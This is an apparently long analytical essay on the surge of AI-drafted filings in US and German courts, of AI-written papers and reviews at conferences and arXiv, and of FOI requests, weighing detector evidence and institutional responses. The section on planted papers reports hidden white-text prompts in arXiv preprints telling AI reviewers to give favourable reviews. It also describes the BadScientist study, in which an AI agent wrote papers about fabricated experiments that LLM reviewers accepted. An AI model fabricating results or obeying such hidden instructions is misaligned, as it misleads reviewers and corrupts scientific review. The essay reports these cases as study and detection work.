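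Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged AI-generated text in 1% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The 2026 figure has a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 24%. The sample came from a public archive that relies on uploads, mostly from lawyers, journalists and researchers, so it underrepresents complaints filed without a lawyer. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

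Self-represented cases in Vermont's federal court rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigration applicants who wanted a judge to order the government to decide their long-delayed applications. They had found instructions online, and one widely shared guide advised having Microsoft's Copilot draft the petition and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Each petitioner had a specific complaint about a real delay, so the most obvious way to reduce these filings was for the immigration agency to decide applications faster. Vermont was an outlier, though, and leaving it out hardly changes the national figures.

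### Georgetown Law's objections

In *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Georgetown Law argues that the evidence doesn't show that AI is driving the increase. Shah and Levy largely concede this. They say they haven't identified a causal effect, and there was no comparison group because everyone gained access to chatbots at once. But their conclusion still calls the increase "technology-driven", so the criticism is fair.

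Georgetown Law also objects that filings started rising in 2021, well before ChatGPT, but this objection is weaker. In Shah and Levy's second dataset, which gives somewhat higher shares, self-represented litigants appeared in 14.1% of cases in 2019, 12.5% in 2021, 14.1% in 2022 and 19.9% by 2025. The rise from 2021 to 2022 therefore only reversed the pandemic dip. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar pattern in about 2.8 million filings. The share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterwards.

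Debt is a more plausible alternative, but it would produce more self-represented defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs. US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and Georgetown Law points out that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. People short of money might also sue their lenders or employers without a lawyer, but if they accounted for most of the increase, we'd expect a larger share of self-represented plaintiffs to need fee waivers. Cohen-Sasson found that the share with waivers fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

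The number with waivers still grew, because there were so many more plaintiffs. Applying these percentages to Cohen-Sasson's average quarterly filings gives about 1,760 before ChatGPT and 2,310 after it, or roughly a quarter of the total increase. So hardship could explain some of the growth, but most of the additional plaintiffs seem to have paid $405 to sue. (Someone can be deep in debt without qualifying for a waiver, so this doesn't rule out a larger role for hardship.)

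Georgetown Law also sees an increase in Shah and Levy's own data, with the self-represented share rising from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. Shah and Levy cite an earlier study that found the rate stable through the Great Recession. If Georgetown Law is right, a bad economy alone can raise the share by several percentage points.

Weaker federal enforcement is another possible explanation for the increase. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation, leaving more people to sue for themselves. But much of the increase came earlier. The self-represented share rose by 3.1 points in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration, and by 2.3 points in 2025. The number of cases, however, rose by about 4,100 in 2024 and 10,000 in 2025, so weaker enforcement may be an important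 reason for the latest and largest jump.

Shah and Levy found that the increase was concentrated in relatively simple cases, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and nearly absent from complex ones such as patents. They take this as a sign of AI use, because AI helps most when drafting the complaint is the main obstacle. Georgetown Law replies that people with patents tend to be rich, so an increase caused by financial hardship would show the same pattern. All but six states also exceeded their highest annual count from before ChatGPT, which makes a local cause unlikely but doesn't rule out national ones such as debt and federal policy. Asking new plaintiffs whether they used a chatbot, and whether they would have sued without one, would help more here than comparing case types again.

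Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for the AI detector Pangram didn't include legal text. Shah and Levy partly answered this by testing Pangram on 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, and it flagged only one. False positives on ordinary legal prose therefore can't account for a rise to 18%. But most of those complaints probably came from lawyers, so the test is weaker evidence about self-represented people, especially those who write in a second language, whose work detectors wrongly flag more often. Georgetown Law misses this point because it mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as coming from self-represented people. The test also doesn't show how much AI text Pangram missed, though any it missed would make the true share higher.

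The last objection is to calling these litigants a "burden". Georgetown Law argues that this blames people for using the one kind of help they can afford, and that Shah and Levy haven't shown the new cases are weaker. Among cases resolved within 180 days, settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and dismissals from 60% to 63%, while other losses fell from 19% to 13%. These figures give little reason to think the average case got worse. But a well-founded case takes at least as much of a judge's time as a hopeless one, so the workload can grow even if every new plaintiff is in the right. "Demand" would be a better word, since it leaves open whether the problem is the plaintiffs or the shortage of judges.

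Some judges welcome the help that AI gives these litigants. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* quotes Michael Scudder, a federal appeals judge, who sees "great promise for enhancing access to justice". According to the same article, up to half of low-income tenants facing eviction in New York go to court without a lawyer, even though the law guarantees them one.

### Complaints with more citations and more dismissals

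Cohen-Sasson also asked how AI-drafted complaints fare. He examined 12,842 self-represented complaints, mostly about civil rights and other federal statutes, and scored each for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Some human writing also scores highly, so he compared the results with complaints from before ChatGPT. Among complaints that didn't use a court's standard form, the share flagged as AI-drafted rose by 13.9 percentage points.

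The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Yet among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered. Their win rate was slightly lower, but so few cases reached a judgment for either side that the difference could easily be due to chance.

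This doesn't mean that using a chatbot hurts a case. People with weak claims may be most likely to rely on a chatbot, perhaps because lawyers have turned them down. Cases that end quickly are also overrepresented, since many recent cases are still pending.

The dismissal gap also fits Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes have hardly changed overall. Flagged complaints made up about 17% of the cases Cohen-Sasson compared, so a gap of 7.5 points would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about 1.3 points.

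Cohen-Sasson points out that even if AI doesn't improve anyone's chances, more people can win because more people sue. In Shah and Levy's counts of cases resolved within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 to 900 a quarter and dismissals from about 1,200 to 2,500, or roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. Whether the extra settlements justify the extra dismissals depends on what the settlements were worth to the people who got them, which neither study measured.

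### State courts and German social courts

State and local courts handle more than 90% of US civil litigation, and their filing fees are usually lower than those of federal courts. Stanford researchers measured AI use in four of these courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the researchers' summary, reports that almost none of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, showed signs of AI use in 2022, but more than a third did in 2026. They found a similar share in San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

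An uncalibrated AI detector can tell us little about legal writing. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints. Pangram and another tool either failed to detect AI or needed extensive tuning. These results support Georgetown Law's warning against applying Shah and Levy's method to state courts without changes.

The team then collected court filings in which judges had found invented citations, which were almost certainly written with AI's help, and added comparison documents. They used these to calibrate the detectors, then estimated how many new complaints looked more like the filings with invented citations than like complaints from before ChatGPT. The researchers call these estimates conservative, since someone who uses AI carefully may well produce text unlike the filings with invented citations.

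In Santa Clara, the share of self-represented people's complaints that showed signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed these signs. Most invented citations come from people without lawyers, so the method might partly be detecting how such people write rather than AI use. That could inflate the percentages, but it would hardly explain why the share nearly quadrupled in two years.

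These figures describe how people draft complaints. They don't show that AI increased the number of cases, because people who would have sued anyway may have used AI to write their complaints. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that state civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, but court researchers don't know whether AI was responsible. That's doubtful, since only 1% of the federal complaints sampled from 2023 contained AI text. Contract disputes drove the increase, and Georgetown Law notes that a handful of companies bring much of the debt-collection litigation.

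Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about pensions, health insurance and welfare benefits, generally charge benefit claimants no court fees and let them appear without a lawyer, so writing the claim was one of the few remaining obstacles. Some of these courts have seen their caseloads rise by 55%. A court that had been using two-thirds of its capacity couldn't keep up with such an increase. The work per case is also hard to cut, because the judges have to investigate the facts themselves instead of relying on what the parties submit. Caseload figures alone don't show how much of the rise is due to AI and how much to changes in benefit rules, or why some courts had a larger rise than others.

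### Invented citations

Citing nonexistent cases is a different problem from a rise in filings, because one brief can do damage on its own. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 over a brief in an ordinary lawsuit that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. When Bloomberg Government published *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, the database contained 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. The total passed 1,200 by April 2026, with about 800 from the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By November it exceeded 2,000, most involving people without lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real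 Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

Those 800 US decisions are few compared with the roughly 100,000 self-represented cases that reached federal district courts in fiscal 2023 to 2025, and some of the 800 involve lawyers' mistakes or state cases. The database covers only false citations that judges noticed and wrote about, so the real number is certainly higher. Still, on this evidence, most of the extra work in the courts comes from ordinary filings.

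Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes several kinds of citation error. Software can look up a citation in a database and find that the case doesn't exist, or that the reference belongs to a different case. But a person or program has to read the opinion to find that a page number is wrong, a quotation was altered, or a real case doesn't support the argument.

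A simple lookup would therefore catch the most notorious errors but miss some of the more expensive ones. Dan Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Focal News that he also worries about AI-written arguments that cite nothing false but nobody should rely on. As models invent fewer cases, judges may spend less time on missing citations and more on such arguments.

### Court responses and the right of access

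Courts can restrict how people sue, but the right of access to a court limits those restrictions. The European Court of Human Rights accepts restrictions that serve a legitimate aim, are proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. American law uses different tests but raises a similar practical question of whether a measure saves enough work to justify the risk that someone with a genuine claim never gets a decision.

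Filing bans are the strictest response. A US federal judge can order someone who has repeatedly brought frivolous lawsuits to get permission before filing another. The order follows proven abuse by a named person, and a good claim can still get through, so it interferes little with other people's access. However, these orders would do little about the present rise. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in it before, compared with 70% of the unflagged complaints. Even a ban on every repeat plaintiff, which no court could justify, wouldn't stop most of the flagged complaints. Judges would also have to read the requests for permission.

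Length limits suit the problem better, because much of the extra work comes from what people file after the complaint. Federal rules already require a "short and plain statement" of the claim, and many courts limit the length of written arguments. A limit leaves everyone free to sue, and chatbots make it easier to comply because they can shorten a document as easily as they can lengthen it. Judges would need to allow exceptions for complicated cases and for people who struggle to condense their story. A page limit on each document doesn't stop someone from filing ten of them, so courts may need to limit the number of motions as well.

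Rules on disclosing AI use vary widely. Anyone who uses AI to prepare a document for the federal court in the Northern District of Texas must say so on its first page, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements, as the R Street Institute notes in *Due Processing*. In North Carolina, only one trial court district had adopted an order on AI when Denning wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*. Disclosure takes the filer almost no effort, but it saves the court little work, because a judge still has to read the document and the statement doesn't show whether the citations are real. Labels are also a poor way to choose which complaints to check if 72% of those from self-represented litigants involve AI, as in Santa Clara. They could even harm access to the courts if judges took labelled complaints less seriously. Asking every filer to confirm that they have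 checked their citations would be more useful, and wouldn't single anyone out for using AI.

Fines address false citations more directly. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs over AI-generated errors, OPB reports. People without lawyers usually face smaller penalties, such as the $1,500 an Illinois judge imposed on one plaintiff in March 2026. US courts have fined at least 24 self-represented litigants since mid-2023, according to TechRound. So few cases lead to fines that most people have probably never heard of them. A fine also comes after the judge and the other side have lost time. It seems fair for a lawyer, who has a professional duty to check, or for someone who repeats the mistake after a warning. For someone who trusted a chatbot once, a large fine could cost more than the claim was worth and discourage others with good cases.

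Checking citations when someone files would help more. If the software couldn't find a case, the clerk's office could ask the person to correct the reference or supply a copy. The court should still accept the complaint, because databases have gaps and a rejection could cause the person to miss a legal deadline. The Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, already offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records.

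Courts could also use AI to process cases faster. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that over 60% of federal judges have tried AI at least once. In *Judging AI* (2025), the judge in a Texas voting-rights trial with thousands of pages of evidence describes how such tools might ease the heaviest work. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing the federal guidance that they say bars judges from drafting opinions with AI. They also suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist district judges, or to a new lower court that would triage them mostly with AI.

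The risk depends on what the court uses the software for. If it sorts complaints by subject, finds missing signatures or summarises a long record, a clerk can correct its mistakes. Recommending dismissal is riskier, because the software would be trained on past decisions, in which self-represented people nearly always lose. It might learn to flag unpolished complaints instead of bad claims, a mistake judges are supposed to avoid under *Haines v. Kerner*. A court could test for this by having judges decide a random sample of the cases marked for dismissal, without showing them the software's recommendation. The test would use up some of the time saved, but without it the court wouldn't know how many good claims it was dismissing.

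## Scientific peer review and preprint servers

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to a few researchers in the same field, who advise whether to accept it, usually without pay. Preprint servers post papers without waiting for peer review. The largest, arXiv, covers physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. Its volunteer moderators check only whether a paper meets basic scholarly standards and is in the right category.

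Authors and reviewers are mostly the same people. Big AI conferences often require people who submit papers to review several others, so extra submissions bring some extra reviewers. But someone who uses AI to write ten papers a year instead of two doesn't gain time for reviewing, and may be tempted to have AI write the reviews as well. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, warns of a feedback loop in which AI reviews papers written by AI.

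AI has removed much of the effort of writing a paper, but Ma argues that it hasn't made papers much easier to check. Each reviewer still has to find the evidence for every claim and work out what the author left unstated. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a blog post about AI and scholarly publishing, quotes Raphael Wimmer, a German researcher who used an OpenAI tool to write a paper in 54 seconds about an experiment he never performed. If four reviewers each spent four hours on such a paper (a guess), their combined time would be about a thousand times what it took to write.

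### How much of the growth comes from AI

Submissions to AI conferences were rising fast before chatbots could write papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 3,240 papers in 2017 and 9,467 in 2020. The total grew slowly to 10,411 in 2022, then doubled to 21,575 in 2025. AAAI received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 meeting, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received about 19,500 for 2026, up from about 11,600 for 2025.

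The growth before 2020 came from the popularity of the field, which has attracted far more money and students since then, so the timing of the latest surge can't show how much of it is due to writing tools. The text of the papers is better evidence. According to a summary of Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, Pangram's detector judged 1% of the ICLR papers to be fully AI-generated, and found that 9%, or about 1,750 papers, had more than half their text written by AI. Even if none of those 1,750 would have existed without AI, they would account for less than a quarter of the increase over the previous year. This estimate leaves out any extra papers that people were able to produce because AI wrote their code or polished their drafts.

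The figures for arXiv cover more fields. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by an average of 9.6% a year over the first eight years. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. The actual total was roughly 15,600 higher, and this excess made up 39% of the month's submissions. Some of the excess reflects AI's popularity as a subject, since submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years. But 闻 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, notes that other categories roughly doubled over the same period, which AI's popularity can't easily explain.

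Naito cites more direct evidence from a study of over two million preprints. Researchers who adopted LLMs increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Some of them might have published more anyway, and the extra papers are not necessarily bad.

The management journal Organization Science has seen submissions rise by 42% since ChatGPT appeared. Its editors used Pangram to sort manuscripts by how much of the text AI had written, and *Flooded Zones Part 1* quotes their findings. Papers with little or no AI text became less common, while every category with more AI text grew. The journal must have received papers from new authors or more papers from existing ones, because regular authors switching to AI would have changed this mix without raising the total. The AI-heavy manuscripts were also harder to read, with longer words and more jargon, so each one may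 take a reviewer more time.

Papers that report no experiments seem to attract the most AI writing. NeurIPS ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. Pangram scored 273 (28.2%) at 100%, meaning that it found AI-generated text in every stretch it examined, though a person may have written some of the words. The organisers were surprised because the reported false positive rate was below 0.1%, which would produce at most about one false positive in 969 submissions.

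### One in five reviews at ICLR 2026

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can analyse them. In November 2025, after researchers complained about long, vague reviews that cited nonexistent work, Pangram scanned all 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference. It judged 15,899 (21%) to be fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

To measure false positives, the company ran the same detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. There were more than 10,000 of these, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The detector labelled none as fully AI-generated and 12 as edited with AI. With no errors in 10,000 cases, the true rate of wrongly labelling reviews as fully AI-generated is probably below 3 in 10,000, or about 23 of the 75,800 reviews.

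This is stronger evidence than detectors usually provide, because the control reviews were the same kind of text from the same conference. But the company tested its own product, and people may have begun to write more like chatbots since 2022. The test also can't measure how many AI-written reviews the detector missed.

The detector's label doesn't show what the reviewer did before the text was written. One reviewer might read a paper carefully, list its faults in rough notes and ask a chatbot to turn them into paragraphs. Another might upload the paper without reading it. Pangram might label both reviews as fully AI-generated, though only the first contains a scientist's judgment.

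The 21% also doesn't measure rule-breaking, because ICLR (2025) lets authors and reviewers use LLMs if they disclose it, take responsibility for the output and make no false or misleading claims. The organisers said they wouldn't base decisions solely on AI detectors because of the risk of false positives.

Each paper received about four reviews. If AI-written reviews were spread at random, 61% of papers would have at least one, but only about 3%, or some 600 papers, would have three or more. Most authors would then have had several reviews written at least partly by a person. The actual spread was probably less even, since a reviewer who uses AI for one paper is likely to use it for every paper they review.

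### Invented references in accepted papers

References to papers that don't exist are another way to check how carefully people write and review, because anyone can look them up. GPTZero, another detection company, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its software flagged references it couldn't find, and its staff then checked them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the staff confirmed 100 references as probably invented, in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. Each of the 53 papers had passed three to five reviewers.

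*Phantom references* (Russinovich et al., 2026), which Naito cites, found a higher rate. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. GPTZero counted papers with even one such reference, so the gap would be wider if both studies used the same threshold. The inclusion of a second conference could explain part of the difference, as could a looser standard for what counts as "likely" invented.

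These counts depend heavily on the method used to check references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) withdrew its earlier estimate that 17% of citations in a set of AI survey papers couldn't be traced. The software that extracted references from PDF files had run words together and mistaken pieces of tables for references, and these errors looked just like invented citations. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. GPTZero's 1.1% is therefore a safer minimum than any figure from software alone.

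Some untraceable references also predate chatbots. *GhostCite* (2026) found one in a 2022 USENIX Security paper, which cited a paper that does not appear in the proceedings listed in the reference. People have always made citation errors, so the change in the number of untraceable references over time is more informative than the total.

Invented references have become more common in several fields. Confirmed cases at the main US computing education conference rose from 3 in its 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. A larger study described by The Next Web found invented references in about 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and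 1 in 277 in early 2026.

An invented reference shows that the author failed to check it and that several reviewers missed it, but it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong. These studies covered mostly papers that passed review, so they don't show what share reviewers caught.

For 2026, ICLR added its own check, using software to search for every reference in standard databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging references whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore looked at each flagged submission before the organisers rejected it, and authors could appeal. ICLR says the check partly explains why it rejected an unusually high share of papers without completing their review. The human checks protected honest authors but took up senior volunteers' time.

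### arXiv's new rules

Since the end of October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has required review articles and position papers to have passed peer review elsewhere. arXiv will probably reject papers submitted without proof of acceptance, The Decoder reports. A review article summarises existing research, so a chatbot can draft one without any experiments. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) found 10,063 review articles in computer science on arXiv from 2020 to 2024, with faster growth from about 2022. In one case, more than five reviews of the same new software standard appeared within about a month. The number of people who posted more than three reviews in a month with fewer than two collaborators also rose each year. These patterns are suspicious, but the accompanying detector scores came from an open-source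 tool with no stated error rate.

The rule saves arXiv's moderators from judging these papers but shifts the work to journals and conferences, which also rely on volunteers. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, instead turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators and allow time to write a policy, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

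In January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. Previously, an email address at a reputable research institution was enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The change blocks strangers who post junk, but it also makes submitting harder for researchers who don't know an established author, and it does nothing about prolific authors already on the system.

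In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked LLM output. This includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. 404 Media reports that after the ban, the author can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. A section chair has to confirm each ban, and authors can appeal. The high standard of proof makes wrongful bans unlikely, but it also lets authors avoid a ban by deleting the chatbot's remarks and checking the references. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

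arXiv's broadest restriction took effect on 1 October 2026 and limits each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. The cap covers every category, and rejected papers count toward the monthly limit because moderators have already spent time on them. Previously, moderators could limit unusually prolific people at their discretion. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what rate is reasonable for authors who use AI.

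Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. If he is right, the cap of 24 papers a year targets the main cause of the delays. But it will do little about growth from ordinary researchers, since someone who goes from two papers a year to four is still far below the cap. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

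arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the first month of its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, or 1% more per day. October is often busier than September, so the rise doesn't show that the cap failed. In 2024, arXiv received about 24,000 papers in October, roughly a sixth more than the month before. A similar rise in 2026 would have brought about 47,000, so the cap may have held back several thousand. However, one earlier autumn is weak evidence of a seasonal pattern, and the total doesn't show whether moderators now have fewer bad papers to read. Waiting times and rejection rates would be more useful measures.

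### Planted papers and hidden instructions

Researchers have long tested peer review with bogus papers. In 2005 three MIT students wrote SCIgen, a program that assembles meaningless computer science papers, and a conference accepted one. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon, working for Science magazine, sent versions of a fake cancer drug study with obvious scientific flaws to 304 open-access journals. By the time he published his results, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. Both stings showed that some publishers barely reviewed what they received, but provided little evidence about reputable conferences.

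In a 2025 test, the company Sakana AI submitted three AI-generated papers to an ICLR workshop, with the agreement of the conference leadership and workshop organisers. Its system, The AI Scientist-v2, proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers, and the team chose which three to submit. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The team withdrew it before publication, as agreed.

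The consent and the withdrawal avoided most of the problems with Weiss's Medicaid comments, and warning the reviewers made the test harder for the system to pass. But one acceptance from three papers is little evidence, and people had picked those three as the best of a larger batch. Workshops also accept a much higher share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana's own team judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. The result shows that a machine could sometimes write an acceptable workshop paper in early 2025, but it is a poor guide to what today's far more capable models could get accepted.

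*BadScientist* (2025) tested whether LLM reviewers would accept papers reporting made-up experiments. An AI agent ran no experiments and wrote papers designed to look convincing, for instance by claiming large improvements or choosing flattering comparisons. LLM reviewers then scored the papers, with acceptance thresholds based on real conference papers. They accepted up to 82% of the fakes, depending on the method of deception. They often noted signs of possible misconduct but still gave a score high enough for acceptance. Telling them to look for fabrication helped only slightly.

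The reviewers in that experiment were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. They also couldn't ask for the code or data, as a suspicious human reviewer might. Still, their comments conflicted with their scores, and a person who read the comments could have stopped some of the papers that passed on score. Any conference that lets software total the scores risks accepting similar papers.

Authors can also exploit AI reviewers by hiding instructions in a paper, for example in white text on a white background. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints on arXiv with hidden text telling an AI to give a favourable review. The organisers of ICML, another large AI conference, used the same trick to catch reviewers in 2026:

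1. Some reviewers had agreed to a rule against using LLMs. The organisers put a hidden instruction in the PDF of each paper, telling an LLM to include two specific phrases in its review.
2. They drew the two phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, which allows more than 14 billion pairs. A person writing a review unaided would almost never use both phrases by chance.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases assigned to each paper and checked the matches by hand.

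They found 795 violations by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers those reviewers had submitted. This method gives much stronger evidence than an AI-text detector, since the phrases show that someone fed the paper to an LLM. However, it catches only reviewers who upload the file and paste the answer without noticing the odd phrases. The 1% is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't contradict the 21% at ICLR, where the rules allowed LLMs.

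The conference could impose this penalty because the reviewers were also authors. A conference has little power over ordinary volunteers, who can stop volunteering, but it can reject the papers of reviewers who want to publish there. The penalty was harsh, because co-authors who had done nothing wrong also had their papers rejected.

### A simulation of journals under rising submissions

In *Tenure Under Pressure*, Jiang (2025) simulated how rising submissions would affect business school researchers. In the model, 30,000 researchers each write about two papers a year and submit them to a pool of 100 journals. The simulation covers six years, the usual time before a tenure decision. Researchers try the most prestigious journals first and move down as they collect rejections.

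Editors in the model can reject a paper at once, without sending it to reviewers, which academics call a desk rejection. Top journals desk-reject 70% of papers to begin with. Because reviewers are scarce, Jiang assumes that editors keep the number of papers sent for review roughly constant. If submissions rise by a factor of $L$ and the original desk rejection rate is $p_0$, the new rate is

$$p(L) = 1 - \frac{1 - p_0}{L}.$$

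When submissions double, the share of papers that top journals send for review falls from 30% to 15%. With the 42% increase that Organization Science reported, a journal that started at Jiang's desk-rejection rate of 70% would have to raise it to 79%. The table gives the results for researchers who keep writing two papers a year while AI raises everyone else's submissions.

| Submissions, compared with the start | Desk rejections at top journals | Papers accepted per researcher in six years | Of these, in top journals |
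|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 70% | 4.55 | 1.56 |
| 2 times | 85% | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| 3 times | 90% | 2.79 | 0.65 |
| 5 times | 94% | 1.95 | 0.40 |
| 10 times | 97% | 1.08 | 0.21 |

In another version, if 10% of researchers use AI to write 20 papers a year, they each publish about 35 in six years, while everyone else's output falls from 4.55 papers each to 3.53. A committee that judged the others by the standards of earlier years would conclude that they had become less productive, although they were working just as hard.

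Jiang describes these as precautionary scenarios, not forecasts. The model assumes that AI multiplies output by ten, that journals never publish more, and that no papers go to preprint servers instead. Relaxing any of these assumptions would make the results less severe.

In one respect, though, the model probably understates the damage. Its journals are supposed to have a fixed capacity, but in the version with early adopters they accept 48% more papers in total, because authors send rejected papers straight to another journal and the formula counts only the initial doubling. Desk rejections rise 3.6-fold. If the journals accepted no more papers than before and the two groups kept the same shares of accepted papers, researchers without AI would publish about 2.4 papers each instead of 3.53.

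In the model, every paper at the same journal also has the same chance of a desk rejection, regardless of quality. Editors who could recognise careless work would spare good authors much of this loss. But editors often decide from the title, abstract and cover letter, and Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, says that even skimming the full text often fails to reveal that an AI-written paper is poor.

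## Freedom of information offices

An official who receives a freedom of information (FOI) request has to find out whether the records exist, even if the request is rambling, and generally can't demand a reason for it. A journal editor, by contrast, can reject a careless paper after reading the abstract.

In September 2025, someone using the name "M. Public" wrote five short paragraphs to Australia's Attorney-General's Department, asking for any briefing with evidence that AI bots were making FOI requests at scale. Right to Know, a website for such requests, published the correspondence as *Evidence related to AI bots making FOI requests*. The department asked for 30 days on top of the statutory 30, because demand had risen and it hadn't yet allocated a case officer. It also proposed to leave out duplicates and personal details. M. Public agreed to the exclusions but not the extension. Staff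 then had to find the documents, decide what to release and write a statement of reasons. They later sent a second bundle because an article in the first was behind a paywall.

Australian agencies spent more than a million hours and A$86.2 million processing freedom of information requests in 2023–24, according to a ministerial speech released with the Attorney-General's Department's *Talking Points* (2025). They received roughly 34,800 requests that year, for an average of about 29 hours and A$2,500 per request. About three-quarters of requests come from people seeking information about themselves. At the Department of Home Affairs, these requests average about 175 pages, which an official has to check for sensitive details, according to *Chapter 2* of the Parliament of Australia's report on a bill to change the system.

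### Fees, ceilings and refusals in three countries

The basic deadline for answering a request is 20 working days in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 30 days in Australia. None of the three national laws imposes an application fee, but each gives agencies some way to limit the work.

| | US (federal) | UK | Australia now | Australia's 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application fee | None | None | None since 2010 | Set by regulation, except for one's own information |
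| Ceiling on work | No fixed figure | £600 for central government, £450 for most other bodies | No fixed figure, but agencies may refuse work that would "substantially and unreasonably" divert resources | 40 hours |
| Vexatious requests | No general power to refuse | Agency may refuse the request | Regulator may declare a person vexatious | Agency may refuse the request |

US agencies can charge commercial users for staff time, while journalists pay only for copies. Australian agencies can also charge for time spent on requests that aren't about the requester.

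Australia's Attorney-General's Department defended its 40-hour cap by telling the Senate inquiry that Britain's £600 limit allowed up to 40 hours. That figure is correct for Scotland, whose separate FOI law caps the rate for staff time at £15 an hour. The UK Act sets the rate at £25, which gives 24 hours. But the UK limit covers only finding and extracting the information, while the Australian cap would also have covered reviewing and redacting it, often the slowest part.

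### Australia's evidence for AI bots

The Labor government introduced the bill in September 2025. Health Minister Mark Butler defended the fee, saying that anonymous requests were inundating the government. He said the government didn't know where they came from, but he was sure that many were "AI or bot-generated" (Region, 2025).

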